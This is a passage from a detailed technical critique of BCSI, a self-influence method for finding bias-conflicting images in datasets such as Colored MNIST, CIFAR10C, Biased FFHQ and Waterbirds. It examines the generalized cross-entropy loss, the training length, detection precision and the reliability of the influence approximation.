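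BFFHQ does not obviously fit this prediction. Jung and colleagues found that among the 100 portraits with the highest BCSI, clear counterexamples, such as boys and very elderly women, scored highest. Young men somewhat older than the boys, and elderly women who looked younger, scored lower. Age is easiest to see in the clear cases, so the per-example condition suggests their loss should be lower. Leverage might explain the discrepancy, because the theorem only concerns the loss, and boys and very old women are rare in this dataset and probably have unusual features.

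The theorem doesn't give the length of the early period. But Fazla and Hashemi derive an approximate formula for the acceleration of the margins, which implies that the margins of conflicting examples start to fall more slowly whenever the condition holds. This agrees with Nam and colleagues' experiments, in which the loss on conflicting examples rose and later fell. A detector would benefit from a loss function that delays this recovery.

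### Generalized cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, introduced such a loss for a different purpose. They wanted networks to ignore wrong labels. If p is the probability that the model gives to the label, generalized cross-entropy (GCE) is

GCE = (1 − p^q)/q

where q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, GCE becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is the mean absolute error up to a constant factor. Mean absolute error is robust to wrong labels but trains slowly. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object, it reached at most 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. Zhang and Sabuncu chose values of q in between to get some of both advantages.

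The effect of q is visible in the gradient. The derivative of −log p with respect to p is −1/p, and the derivative of GCE is −p^(q−1), which is the same quantity times p^q. By the chain rule, the same factor carries over to every parameter:

gradient of GCE = p^q × gradient of cross-entropy

With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.9^0.7 = 0.93, and one with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.1^0.7 = 0.20. GCE gives relatively more weight to examples that the model already fits, and most of these are aligned if the model relies on the shortcut.

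The cross-entropy gradient is larger for examples that the model gets wrong, so even with these weights, an aligned example does not necessarily have more effect than a conflicting one. The gradient's size with respect to the model's output is 1 − p, which I call the example's pull in the following table.

| Probability of correct label | Pull under cross-entropy | Weight p^0.7 | Pull under GCE |
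|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A conflicting example at p = 0.1 pulls nine times as hard as an aligned example at p = 0.9 under cross-entropy, and about twice as hard under GCE. The aligned examples still have the larger total pull because there are so many more of them. With 95 aligned examples at 0.9 and 5 conflicting ones at 0.1, the aligned group's total pull is about twice that of the conflicting group under cross-entropy and about ten times under GCE. The last row of the table shows that as the model gets an example more wrong, the example's pull keeps growing under cross-entropy but eventually shrinks towards zero under GCE, so the model mostly stops learning from it.

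GCE amplifies whichever signal the network learns first. At the start of training, the network assigns similar probabilities to all examples' labels, so the examples have similar weights. The weights separate only after the network begins to fit some examples better than others. If the task were easier to learn than the shortcut, GCE would strengthen the task signal instead. Mislabeled examples also get low weights, as Zhang and Sabuncu intended, so GCE doesn't distinguish them from bias-conflicting examples.

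Nam and colleagues had already used GCE to train a biased network in 2020, with q = 0.7 taken from Zhang and Sabuncu. Their network fitted the aligned examples perfectly, but its accuracy on conflicting ones was close to random guessing, compared with about 50% for an ordinary network.

PGD, which *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) describes in detail, is also a close predecessor of BCSI. PGD trains a classifier with GCE, computes the norm of each example's cross-entropy gradient in the last layer, and uses these norms as sampling weights to train a second classifier. BCSI also includes the inverse Hessian in its score, and selects a small set of examples instead of resampling the whole dataset.

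Fazla and Hashemi make a model biased in another way, by giving every example a new weight of exp(−loss/median loss) after each epoch. An example with zero loss has a weight of 1, one with the median loss has 0.37, and one with three times the median has 0.05.

### The algorithm, step by step

Jung and colleagues use the same procedure and settings on all datasets:

1. Train a randomly initialized ResNet-18 for five epochs with GCE.
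2. Compute the self-influence of every training image on this model, using the gradient and Hessian of the last layer only.
3. Sort the images of each class by score and take the top 100.
4. Repeat the first three steps with two other random initializations, and keep only the images that are in all three selections.

The result is the pivotal set, which they then use to fine-tune a biased model.

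Ranking within each class ensures that each run selects images from every class. Waterbirds has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so images selected from a single ranking could come mostly from one class.

The number 100 is a compromise because users don't know how many conflicting examples there are. In the 0.5% version of CIFAR10C, one run selects 1,000 images from ten classes, but only 228 conflicting images exist, so at least 77% of the selection is aligned. In Waterbirds, only 56 waterbirds have a land background, so at least 44 of the 100 selected waterbirds are aligned.

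The intersection is meant to remove many of these errors, and it raises precision by 16% on average. It works best on aligned images that scored high by chance in one run, since they are unlikely to score high again in two others. It helps less with aligned images that would mislead any model that relies on the shortcut, such as a gull over a lake that looks like a field.

Finding the pivotal set requires three extra runs. On CIFAR10C, this took 11.5 minutes with the runs in sequence and 3.9 minutes in parallel, compared with 22.6 minutes for one ordinary training run.

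### How much the choice of loss matters

Jung and colleagues tested four losses for the detector: cross-entropy (CE), GCE, symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), and a combination of normalized and reverse cross-entropy (NCE+RCE). The last two come from research on wrong labels, and both include reverse cross-entropy, which is proportional to 1 − p, as is GCE with q = 1. Like GCE, reverse cross-entropy reduces the influence of examples that the model fits badly.

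The table shows accuracy after repair, so it measures detection only indirectly. The repaired model was first trained with SelecMix, an existing debiasing method that trains on mixtures of pairs of images. Accuracy is for conflicting images in BFFHQ and for the worst group in Waterbirds, with standard errors over three runs.

| Loss used to train the detector | BFFHQ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| No detector (SelecMix alone) | 63.1 ± 2.3 | 74.7 ± 1.1 |
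| CE | 62.7 ± 3.7 | 88.7 ± 0.5 |
| GCE | 65.8 ± 3.1 | 89.7 ± 0.4 |
| SCE | 66.2 ± 0.5 | 89.5 ± 0.4 |
| NCE+RCE | 67.7 ± 2.0 | 89.7 ± 0.4 |

On Waterbirds, a detector trained with plain cross-entropy gives 14 of the 15 points that GCE gains over SelecMix alone, so GCE itself adds little. On BFFHQ, cross-entropy brings no improvement, and Jung and colleagues conclude that it fails. That may be right, but the gap between cross-entropy and GCE is 3.1 points, and each figure has a standard error of more than 3. I don't think three runs are enough to rank these losses on BFFHQ.

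The paper's precision tables contain a more direct test of GCE. The "SI" baseline also comes from models trained for five epochs, so it differs from BCSI only in the loss. GCE has higher precision in most of these comparisons, but not on CIFAR10C at 0.5%.

The loss made a much bigger difference for Nam and colleagues, who trained a second network to concentrate on the examples that the biased network got wrong. At a minority fraction of 1%, the second network reached 74.0% accuracy on Colored MNIST when the biased network used GCE and 49.9% when it used cross-entropy. Ordinary training reached 50.3%. On their first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the second network reached 41.4% with GCE and 25.2% with cross-entropy, and ordinary training reached 22.7%.

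The length of training probably explains much of the contrast. Nam and colleagues' biased network trains alongside the second one for 100 epochs on Colored MNIST and 200 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy, that is long enough for it to learn part of the task. A detector that stops after five epochs has less time to learn it under any loss. Early stopping and GCE seem to be partial substitutes, and GCE matters more the longer the detector trains.

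### Are five epochs the right length?

Jung and colleagues used five epochs for every dataset to avoid tuning the number for each one. They chose five to fall within a range of 500 to 2,000 iterations, where one iteration is a training step on one batch of images. They base this range on a finding that, as they describe it, the main directions of a network's weights are settled in that period.

The range comes from Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), who studied a different question in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, removed the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their values at an early iteration, and repeated the process. When they reset to iteration 500 or later, the pruned network could match the full one with 16.8% of its weights. Resetting to iterations after 2,000 brought essentially no further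 benefit.

This experiment involves no shortcut. Frankle and colleagues measured an accuracy of 55% after 400 iterations and nearly 80% after 2,000, compared with 91.5% at the end of training, so on ordinary data the network learns most of the task before the end of the range. A strong shortcut would presumably slow this learning, but the range doesn't show by how much.

Five epochs also fall outside the range on some datasets, unless the batch size varies a lot between datasets. Jung and colleagues give the optimizer, learning rate and number of epochs when they describe the training setup, but not the batch size. The table shows the number of iterations for two common batch sizes.

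| Dataset | Five epochs, batches of 256 | Five epochs, batches of 128 | Batch sizes that give 500 to 2,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1,075 | 2,150 | about 138 to 550 |
| CIFAR10C | 880 | 1,760 | about 113 to 450 |
| BFFHQ | 375 | 750 | 48 to 192 |
| Waterbirds | 95 | 190 | 12 to 48 |

No single batch size works for all four datasets, because Waterbirds needs batches of at most 48 images and Colored MNIST needs at least 138. With batches of 256, the Waterbirds detector would stop after 95 iterations, less than a fifth of the minimum.

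This weakens the justification more than the method. Sagawa and colleagues' network relied almost entirely on the background after one pass over Waterbirds, so a detector may not need 500 iterations on that dataset. Results were also similar for 3 to 11 epochs, which suggests that the exact number isn't critical.

There is less reason to expect that five epochs will suit a new dataset. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists earlier studies in which the "early phase" of training on CIFAR data lasts 10 to 20, 40 to 60 or 25 to 100 epochs, depending on what the researchers measured. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* reports the best training length for a biased classifier on several datasets:

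| Dataset | Minority fraction 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10 epochs | 10 | 1 to 2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 100 to 160 | 60 to 160 | 20 |
| Biased CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut) | 160 | 160 | 160 |

These lengths gave the best accuracy for a method that reweights the training loss, so they may not be the best for BCSI. Still, the best length ranges from 1 to 160, and on the first two datasets it is much shorter at a minority fraction of 5% than at 0.5%. We would expect this if having more conflicting examples leads the classifier to learn the task sooner.

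Jung and colleagues saw precision fall during training on data similar to Corrupted CIFAR-10, but they measured plain self-influence on models trained with cross-entropy. A detector trained with GCE may stay biased for much longer, as Nam and colleagues' biased network did. If so, the long training times on Corrupted CIFAR-10 would not contradict Jung and colleagues' result, and stopping at exactly five epochs would matter less.

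## How detection precision changes with the minority fraction

Jung and colleagues compared plain self-influence (SI) with BCSI on versions of Colored MNIST and CIFAR10C with different minority fractions. Both scores come from the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained for five epochs, and the number of flagged images equals the true number of bias-conflicting images. The table gives precision in per cent, averaged over three runs, with standard errors.

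| Dataset | Minority fraction | SI precision | BCSI precision | SI lift | BCSI lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 31.9 ± 2.9 | 92.1 ± 0.2 | 64 | 184 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 39.4 ± 1.4 | 82.9 ± 1.4 | 20 | 41 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 37.9 ± 0.8 | 44.0 ± 3.8 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR10C | 0.5% | 63.3 ± 1.8 | 38.3 ± 2.5 | 127 | 77 |
| CIFAR10C | 2% | 20.2 ± 2.2 | 50.5 ± 0.3 | 10 | 25 |
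| CIFAR10C | 5% | 42.2 ± 1.7 | 60.5 ± 1.9 | 8.4 | 12 |
| CIFAR10C | 20% | 41.1 ± 0.1 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR10C | 50% | 58.7 ± 0.3 | 71.8 ± 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

BCSI has the higher average in seven of the eight rows. On CIFAR10C its precision nearly doubles as the minority fraction rises from 0.5% to 50%, while its lift falls from 77 to 1.4. On Colored MNIST both precision and lift fall.

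With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side of the average. For BCSI on Colored MNIST at 5%, the interval is 28% to 60%, which includes the SI figure of 37.9%, so it is unclear which score is better there. In the other seven rows, the intervals for SI and BCSI do not overlap. BCSI is clearly better in six of them, and SI is clearly better in the other, CIFAR10C at 0.5%.

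Jung and colleagues also tested NICO, a set of about 3,000 animal photographs in which the shortcut is the context, such as grass, water or a cage. SI reached a precision of 89.4% and BCSI 90.9%. These figures are among the highest in the paper, but they are hard to interpret because Jung and colleagues don't report NICO's minority fraction. The contexts of each animal follow a long-tailed distribution, and if a large share of the photographs fall outside the most common context, picking at random would also have high precision.

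### Why precision rises on CIFAR10C while lift falls

Much of the rise in precision comes from having fewer aligned images for each conflicting one. At a minority fraction of 0.5%, there are 199 aligned images for every conflicting one. BCSI wrongly flags only 0.3% of the aligned images, but that is about 141 images, more than the 87 conflicting ones it finds. At 50%, there is only one aligned image per conflicting one, so a detector with the same error rates would have much higher precision.

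A simple model can separate this effect from changes in the detector itself. Suppose the scores of aligned and conflicting images form two bell curves of equal width. (Real scores are far more skewed, but precision depends only on their order.) The detector's quality is then the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. BCSI's precision at a minority fraction of 0.5% corresponds to a distance of 2.4. The table shows the precision a detector with this distance would have at the other minority fractions, and the distance that corresponds to BCSI's actual precision.

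| Minority fraction | Precision at a constant distance of 2.4 | Actual BCSI precision | Distance implied by actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38% | 38% | 2.4 |
| 2% | 54% | 50% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 64% | 60% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 79% | 69% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 89% | 72% | 1.2 |

Between 0.5% and 5%, BCSI separates the two groups about equally well, and its precision rises because there are ten times as many conflicting images to find. At 20% and 50%, the separation gets worse, but precision keeps rising. Precision therefore doesn't track the detector's quality, and neither does lift. For the detector with constant distance, lift would fall from 77 to 1.8 because random picking becomes much more precise.

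The worse separation at high minority fractions is consistent with a weaker shortcut. At 50%, half of each class still has the usual corruption, and each of the other nine corruptions covers under 6%, so a network can still gain from using the shortcut. But about 22,500 training images contradict it, so the network gains more from learning the objects than it would at a lower fraction. Ordinary training reaches 71.3% test accuracy on this version, compared with 20.5% on the 0.5% version.

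### Why precision falls on Colored MNIST

On Colored MNIST, the detector itself gets much worse as the minority fraction grows. By the same calculation, the distance between the groups falls from 4.8 at a minority fraction of 0.5% to 3.6 at 2% and 1.7 at 5%. This decline outweighs the arithmetic advantage of having more conflicting images to find.

A likely reason is that digits are easy to learn once there are enough counterexamples. Lee and colleagues' 0.5% version has 249 digits in an unusual colour, and their 5% version has 2,449. Ordinary training on Jung and colleagues' versions reaches 71.8% test accuracy at 0.5%, 93.9% at 2% and 96.3% at 5%. These figures come from complete training runs, but a network that ends up this accurate has probably learned a good deal about digit shapes within five epochs. On CIFAR10C at 5%, ordinary training reaches only 40.2%, so a detector trained for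 only five epochs has probably learned little about the objects.

GCE can't prevent this once it has started, because a conflicting digit regains most of its weight when the model begins to classify it correctly. GCE raises precision over cross-entropy by 60 points at a minority fraction of 0.5%, but by only 6 points at 5%, and the 6-point gain could be due to chance.

Stopping training earlier might help. In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, the best training length on this dataset was much shorter at a minority fraction of 5% than at 0.5%. Jung and colleagues note that tuning the number of epochs for each dataset could improve their results.

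### Why other SI figures are lower

Seven of the eight SI figures in the table are above 25%, yet Jung and colleagues describe the precision of plain SI as mostly below 25%. That description refers to a bar chart of four datasets: Biased FFHQ, Waterbirds, and the 1% versions of Colored MNIST and CIFAR10C. None of these is in the table. The bars have no printed values, but Jung and colleagues drew each panel with a narrow vertical axis, which gives a rough range for SI:

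| Dataset | Range of the axis |
|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 27% to 42% |
| CIFAR10C, 1% | 13% to 23% |
| Biased FFHQ | 6% to 11% |
| Waterbirds | 17% to 19.5% |

For Colored MNIST, the range fits the table, where SI's precision is 31.9% at a minority fraction of 0.5% and 39.4% at 2%. For CIFAR10C, it fits the precision of 20.2% at a minority fraction of 2%. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the choice of datasets.

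Training length may also account for some of the difference. The paper specifies five epochs for the comparison of SI with BCSI but gives no number for the bar chart. If the chart shows fully trained networks, its figures should be lower, because the precision of SI on CIFAR10C drops as training continues.

The table uses five epochs for both scores, so it appears to isolate the effect of GCE. Comparing BCSI with SI on fully trained networks would also include the effect of early stopping and would probably favour BCSI more.

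BCSI also beats SI on the four datasets in the bar chart, but Jung and colleagues show this comparison only in another chart, without numbers.

### The exception at 0.5% on CIFAR10C

In the 0.5% version of CIFAR10C, plain SI finds about 144 of the 228 conflicting images, and BCSI finds about 87. This gap of 25 percentage points is about eight times its standard error, so it is not due to chance variation among the three runs. Jung and colleagues say only that BCSI is better than or comparable to SI in most cases.

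The two numbers are probably not swapped, judging by another result in the paper. In a separate analysis, one BCSI run flagged the top 100 images of each class, 1,000 in total, about 133 of which were conflicting. If BCSI's precision were 63.3%, the top 228 images alone would contain 144. The two lists are not exactly nested, because one ranks all classes together and the other ranks each class separately, but a list more than four times as long should not contain fewer conflicting images. With the printed figure of 38.3%, BCSI finds 87 in the top 228 and another 46 or so in the rest of the 1,000, which is a normal pattern for a ranking.

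The high SI figure also has some indirect support. Jung and colleagues plotted the precision of SI on CIFAR10C over 200 epochs at four minority fractions, on an axis marked up to 60%. In the table, SI reaches only 20.2% at a minority fraction of 2% and 42.2% at 5%, so the axis most likely extends that high to fit the curve for 0.5%.

One possible explanation is that GCE helps little here and has a drawback. With only 228 images contradicting the shortcut, a network trained with cross-entropy for five epochs has hardly begun to learn the objects, so it is already biased without GCE. GCE also reduces the weight of every image that the network fits badly, including aligned images whose corruption is hard to recognize, such as extra brightness on an already bright photograph. Cross-entropy would keep giving these images weight until the network recognized the corruption. Under GCE, their loss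 may stay high, and they may take up places at the top of the list. Colours are easy to recognize, which would explain why BCSI has no such problem on Colored MNIST at 0.5%.

This explanation doesn't fully account for SI's precision, which falls from 63.3% at a minority fraction of 0.5% to 20.2% at 2%, then rises to 42.2% at 5%. The explanation suggests that precision should fall gradually as the minority grows. The distance between the bell curves also falls from 3.2 to 1.3, then rises to 1.7. Ordinary training reaches only 29.0% test accuracy at 2%, so the network hasn't learned much about the objects at that fraction either.

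Numerical problems are another possible explanation. In the histograms for this dataset, SI scores reach about 500,000 and BCSI scores about 25 million. Taken literally, a score of 25 million would mean that removing one image raises its loss by 25 million. If the code used the Hessian of the average loss, every score would be about 45,000 times too large, but even after correcting for that, the highest would correspond to a rise of more than 500, equivalent to a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰ for the correct label. Scores this large suggest that the loss has almost no curvature in some directions. Small errors in those directions could then reorder the top of the list, which could reduce BCSI's precision more than SI's. But BCSI's scores on Colored MNIST at 0.5% are even larger, up to 100 million, and its precision there is 92.1%.

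SI may have high precision for only a short period of training, and five epochs may fall within that period at one minority fraction but not at another. Computing both scores after every epoch at minority fractions of 0.5%, 1% and 2% would test this. Without such a test, there is no good reason to assume that GCE helps when the minority is very small and the shortcut is harder to see than a colour.

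### Precision of the pivotal set

The pivotal set contains the images that three detectors all place in the top 100 of their class. Building it doesn't require knowing the number of conflicting images, so its precision is closer to what a user would get.

| Dataset | Minority fraction | Precision of the pivotal set | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 68.2 ± 4.6 | 136 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 84.6 ± 1.9 | 85 |
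| Colored MNIST | 2% | 97.3 ± 0.5 | 49 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 73.2 ± 6.6 | 15 |
| Biased FFHQ | 0.5% | 66.3 ± 3.9 | 133 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 64.3 ± 1.9 | 13 |

On Colored MNIST at 0.5%, precision is 24 points lower than the 92.1% that BCSI achieves when the list stops at the true number of conflicting images. The score is equally good in both cases, but each detector has to select 1,000 images when only about 249 are conflicting. At least three quarters of its selection is therefore aligned, and the intersection removes only some of those aligned images. At 5%, there are more than enough conflicting images to fill the list, so the drop to 73.2% again suggests that the detector has learned the digits. The standard error at 5% is also the largest in the table, so the detectors probably vary a lot in how much they have learned.

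Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land, so even a perfect ranking would give one run a precision of 78%. In Biased FFHQ, the 96 conflicting portraits limit one run to 48%. The intersection's precision of 66.3% is above that limit, so it must have discarded many aligned portraits. At that precision, the pivotal set can't contain more than about 145 portraits, since no more than 96 of them can be conflicting.

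On NICO, the pivotal set has a precision of 94.0%, with the same uncertainty about what random picking would achieve.

### What the intersection costs

For CIFAR10C, Jung and colleagues report the size and precision of the selection with one detector and with three. Size times precision gives the number of conflicting images found. The percentages in brackets in the table are recall. They are based on Lee and colleagues' counts of conflicting images for minority fractions up to 5%, and on a total of 45,000 images for larger fractions. Lee and colleagues used other corruptions, so their counts are approximate for this dataset.

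| Minority fraction | Precision, one run | Conflicting images found, one run | Images left after three runs | Precision, three runs | Conflicting images found, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13.3% | 133 (58%) | 202 | 45.6% | 92 (40%) |
| 1% | 24.9% | 249 (56%) | 267 | 68.2% | 182 (41%) |
| 2% | 47.1% | 471 (53%) | 388 | 86.1% | 334 (38%) |
| 5% | 76.3% | 763 (34%) | 430 | 96.6% | 416 (19%) |
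| 20% | 97.1% | 971 (11%) | 452 | 99.9% | 452 (5%) |
| 30% | 97.6% | 976 (7%) | 281 | 99.9% | 281 (2%) |
| 50% | 91.3% | 913 (4%) | 145 | 98.3% | 142 (0.6%) |
| 70% | 80.8% | 808 (3%) | 142 | 85.8% | 122 (0.4%) |

At a minority fraction of 0.5%, the intersection discards 757 aligned images and 41 conflicting ones. The final set contains 110 aligned images and only 92 of the dataset's 228 conflicting images. At 20% and above, a single run already has a precision of at least 80%, and the intersection mostly discards correctly detected images. At 50%, it discards 771 conflicting images to raise precision by 7 percentage points.

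The three detectors also make many of the same mistakes. At 0.5%, one run flags 867 of the 44,832 aligned images, and all three detectors flag 110 of them. If their errors were independent, they would probably have no flagged aligned images in common. These 110 images presumably mislead any network that relies on the corruption, for example because their own corruption resembles that of another class.

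In the results for two detectors, the benefit of each extra run shrinks quickly. The second run removes 75% of the aligned images that the first one flagged, and the third removes 50% of those still left. The same two runs remove only 23% and then 10% of the flagged conflicting images. A fourth run would probably remove a still smaller share of the aligned images, because those that survive three runs are the ones the detectors most consistently mistake for conflicting images.

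At a minority fraction of 0.5%, most of the precision gained by intersecting three BCSI runs comes from flagging fewer images. A single run has a precision of 13.3% when it flags 1,000 images and 38.3% when it flags 228. The intersection flags 202 images with a precision of 45.6%. Flagging fewer images therefore accounts for 25 of the 32 points gained, and agreement between the runs accounts for about 7. The main advantage of the intersection is that it shortens the list without anyone having to know the right length.

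Plain SI does even better on this version. Its top 228 images from one run include 144 conflicting ones, which gives it higher precision and recall than the pivotal set from three BCSI runs. Jung and colleagues didn't build a pivotal set from SI on CIFAR10C, and Biased FFHQ and Waterbirds are the only datasets on which they tried a detector trained with cross-entropy. We therefore don't know whether SI would keep its advantage with a fixed selection of 100 images per class.

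### Using the figures without knowing the count

Precision also depends on how many images users flag. On CIFAR10C at 5%, the top 1,000 images (100 per class) have a precision of 76%, while the full list of 2,242 has 60%. This implies a precision of about 48% for the additional 1,242 images. Users can therefore get a cleaner set by flagging fewer images than they believe are bias-conflicting, as long as the set is still large enough for the repair.

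You can't infer the minority fraction from the size of the pivotal set either. Three detectors' lists share 267 images when the minority fraction is 1% and 281 when it is 30%, although precision is 68% at 1% and almost 100% at 30%. The overlap is small at 1% because each detector has to fill most of its list with aligned images, and at 30% because each detector can choose from about 13,500 conflicting images.

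Even a user who knew the minority fraction could not predict BCSI's precision from it. At a fraction of 0.5%, precision is 92% on Colored MNIST and 38% on CIFAR10C. At 5%, it is 44% on Colored MNIST and 60% on CIFAR10C. Precision seems to depend at least as much on how easy the shortcut and the task are to learn as on how common the conflicting images are.

The experiments also cannot separate the effect of the minority fraction from that of the number of conflicting images, because all versions of a dataset are about the same size. The 0.5% version of CIFAR10C has only 228 conflicting images. A dataset of 4.5 million images with the same fraction would have over 22,000, about as many as the 50% version. A network might learn the task much sooner from those than from 228, even though the shortcut would be right just as often.

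## How much the influence approximation matters

The influence formula assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the training loss, that the Hessian is invertible, and that removing an example moves the parameters only a little. BCSI deliberately uses a model that is not at a minimum, and the other two assumptions are also doubtful. This would be a serious problem for predicting the effect of retraining, but it matters less for detection, which only needs to rank the conflicting examples first.

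### Which assumptions BCSI breaks

Jung and colleagues note that the formula is more accurate when the average gradient over the training set is small, as it is at a converged minimum. After five epochs, the gradient usually isn't small. Removing an image and then training the detector to a minimum would also teach the network more of the task, and that extra training could change the loss on the image far more than removing it would.

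*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compares influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response, which is the change in the model when an example's loss is removed and any change to the model's current outputs and parameters is penalized. Before the loss is removed, the current model is the optimum of this problem, even if it has not finished training. Influence computed with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix approximates the response, and for a last layer with cross-entropy that matrix equals the damped Hessian. A damped version of BCSI would therefore estimate how much the loss on an image would rise if the detector stopped fitting that image but otherwise stayed as biased as it is. This seems closer to what detection requires than the effect of retraining.

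Using only the last layer removes negative curvature from the Hessian but not flat directions, so the Hessian has no ordinary inverse. Adding the same numbers to the weights of every class leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 513 parameters per class, so at least 513 directions are completely flat, which is a tenth of all directions with ten classes and half with two. These directions cause no error in exact arithmetic, because an example's gradient has no component in them. A damping constant would make the Hessian invertible, but Jung and colleagues' list of settings doesn't include one.

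Removing a conflicting image from real training could also change the network's features, which the last-layer version of the formula holds fixed.

The influence formula keeps the Hessian fixed, although removing an example also removes the curvature it supplied. *Rescaled Influence Functions* corrects this by dividing each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, between 0 and 1. In the earlier illustration, h is 1/5 for a conflicting example and 1/95 for an aligned one, so the correction would raise their scores by 25% and about 1%. In tests with logistic regression on images, audio and emails, plain influence usually underestimated the effect of removing examples, and the corrected version was much closer. The same happened when the removed example was a car labeled "truck". The correction is largest for examples with unusual features, so omitting it probably distorts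 the size of the scores more than their order.

### Near-singular Hessians and scores in the millions

The histograms in Jung and colleagues show BCSI scores in the millions on datasets other than the 0.5% versions of CIFAR10C and Colored MNIST, too. The table lists the highest value marked on each axis.

| Dataset | Plain SI | BCSI |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 2.5 | 125 million |
| Colored MNIST, 2% | 200,000 | 15 million |
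| Colored MNIST, 5% | 300 | 4 million |
| CIFAR10C, 2% | 2 million | 40 million |
| Waterbirds | 15,000 | 3 million |
| Biased FFHQ | 60,000 | 100,000 |

Influence scores can be extremely large even when the arithmetic is correct. When a model is confidently wrong about an image, the error 1 − p is close to 1, but the image adds almost no curvature because p(1 − p) is close to 0. If few other images add curvature in the same direction, the formula divides a large squared gradient by a tiny number. GCE makes this more likely because it lets the detector stay confidently wrong about conflicting images.

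With cross-entropy and the Hessian of the total loss, self-influence can't exceed (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability the model gives the example's label. A score of 40 million would then need a probability below 1 in 40 million. With the Hessian of the average loss, scores on CIFAR10C are 45,000 times larger, so a probability of about 0.1% is enough, which is plausible for a conflicting image in a heavily biased detector. The score is still absurd as a prediction about retraining, because the formula ignores that the curvature would increase as soon as the parameters moved.

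Numerical error may also contribute. On Colored MNIST, the largest plain SI score is about 2.5 at a minority fraction of 1%, 200,000 at 2%, and 300 at 5%. Nothing in the data changes by a similar factor. Scaling all scores differently from run to run doesn't affect the ranking within a run, but errors that differ between images do.

Damping limits these problems by adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. If an example's gradient has a component g in a direction with curvature c, that direction contributes g²/(c + λ) to the score instead of g²/c. A small λ changes little except in nearly flat directions, where it prevents division by almost zero. A very large λ makes differences in curvature negligible, so the ranking becomes the same as ranking by gradient norm.

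Damping involves a trade-off when finding conflicting examples, because their directions are flatter than those of the majority. The table shows damping applied to the shortcut-only model in the illustration with 95 aligned and 5 conflicting examples.

| Damping λ | Conflicting score divided by aligned score | Part due to leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,037 | 19 |
| 1 | 558 | 10 |
| 10 | 148 | 2.7 |
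| 100 | 65 | 1.2 |

The curvature along the conflicting direction is only about 1 here, so λ = 10 already removes most of the advantage from leverage. The factor of 55 due to squared error does not depend on λ. Users without shortcut labels have no direct way to find the best λ.

### Why a poor estimate can still rank well

The best-known criticism of influence functions in deep learning is that they can be inaccurate estimates of the effects of retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the estimated effects on test images with the actual effects of removing a training image and continuing training from the existing parameters. For the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters on handwritten digits and 0.42 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For a test image with median loss,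 the ResNet-18's correlation was 0.26.

They also found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could matter a great deal. On a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and they had to add damping of 0.001 before they could invert it. But weight decay didn't always help. For the ResNet-18 and the high-loss image on CIFAR-10, the correlation was higher without it (0.69).

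Part of the disagreement comes from the reference used to judge the approximation. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues trained for two more epochs without removing any images, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change this large can easily hide the effect of removing a single image. Later research therefore often uses the proximal Bregman response as the reference, as Choi and colleagues do.

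These results are also weaker evidence about self-influence than about the influence of one image on another. Influence between two images is a sum of positive and negative terms, so small errors can change its sign. Self-influence is a sum of squared terms, each divided by a curvature. If the curvatures are positive, errors in them change the size of the terms but never make them cancel. A conflicting image with a large prediction error can therefore stay near the top of the ranking even if its score is wrong by a factor of ten, as long as most aligned images are far below it.

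Zhu and Cangelosi trained models on random halves of four image datasets and compared the outputs with predictions from influence scores. The average rank correlations were only moderate, between 0.43 and 0.50. Yet when they ranked the original handwritten digits by self-influence, 16 of the top 20 had wrong or ambiguous labels.

### Swapping the estimator

Jung and colleagues replaced the influence formula with each of three alternatives and kept the repair procedure the same. Two of the alternatives, TracIn and Arnoldi, appeared earlier. The third, MoSo ("moving-one-sample-out"), comes from research on pruning datasets.

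| Score used to select images | Biased FFHQ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None (SelecMix alone) | 63.1 ± 2.3 | 74.7 ± 1.1 |
| Basic influence | 65.8 ± 3.1 | 89.7 ± 0.4 |
| TracIn | 69.2 ± 0.5 | 90.4 ± 0.7 |
| MoSo | 63.1 ± 3.3 | 89.7 ± 1.1 |
| Arnoldi | 66.4 ± 3.1 | 71.1 ± 3.1 |

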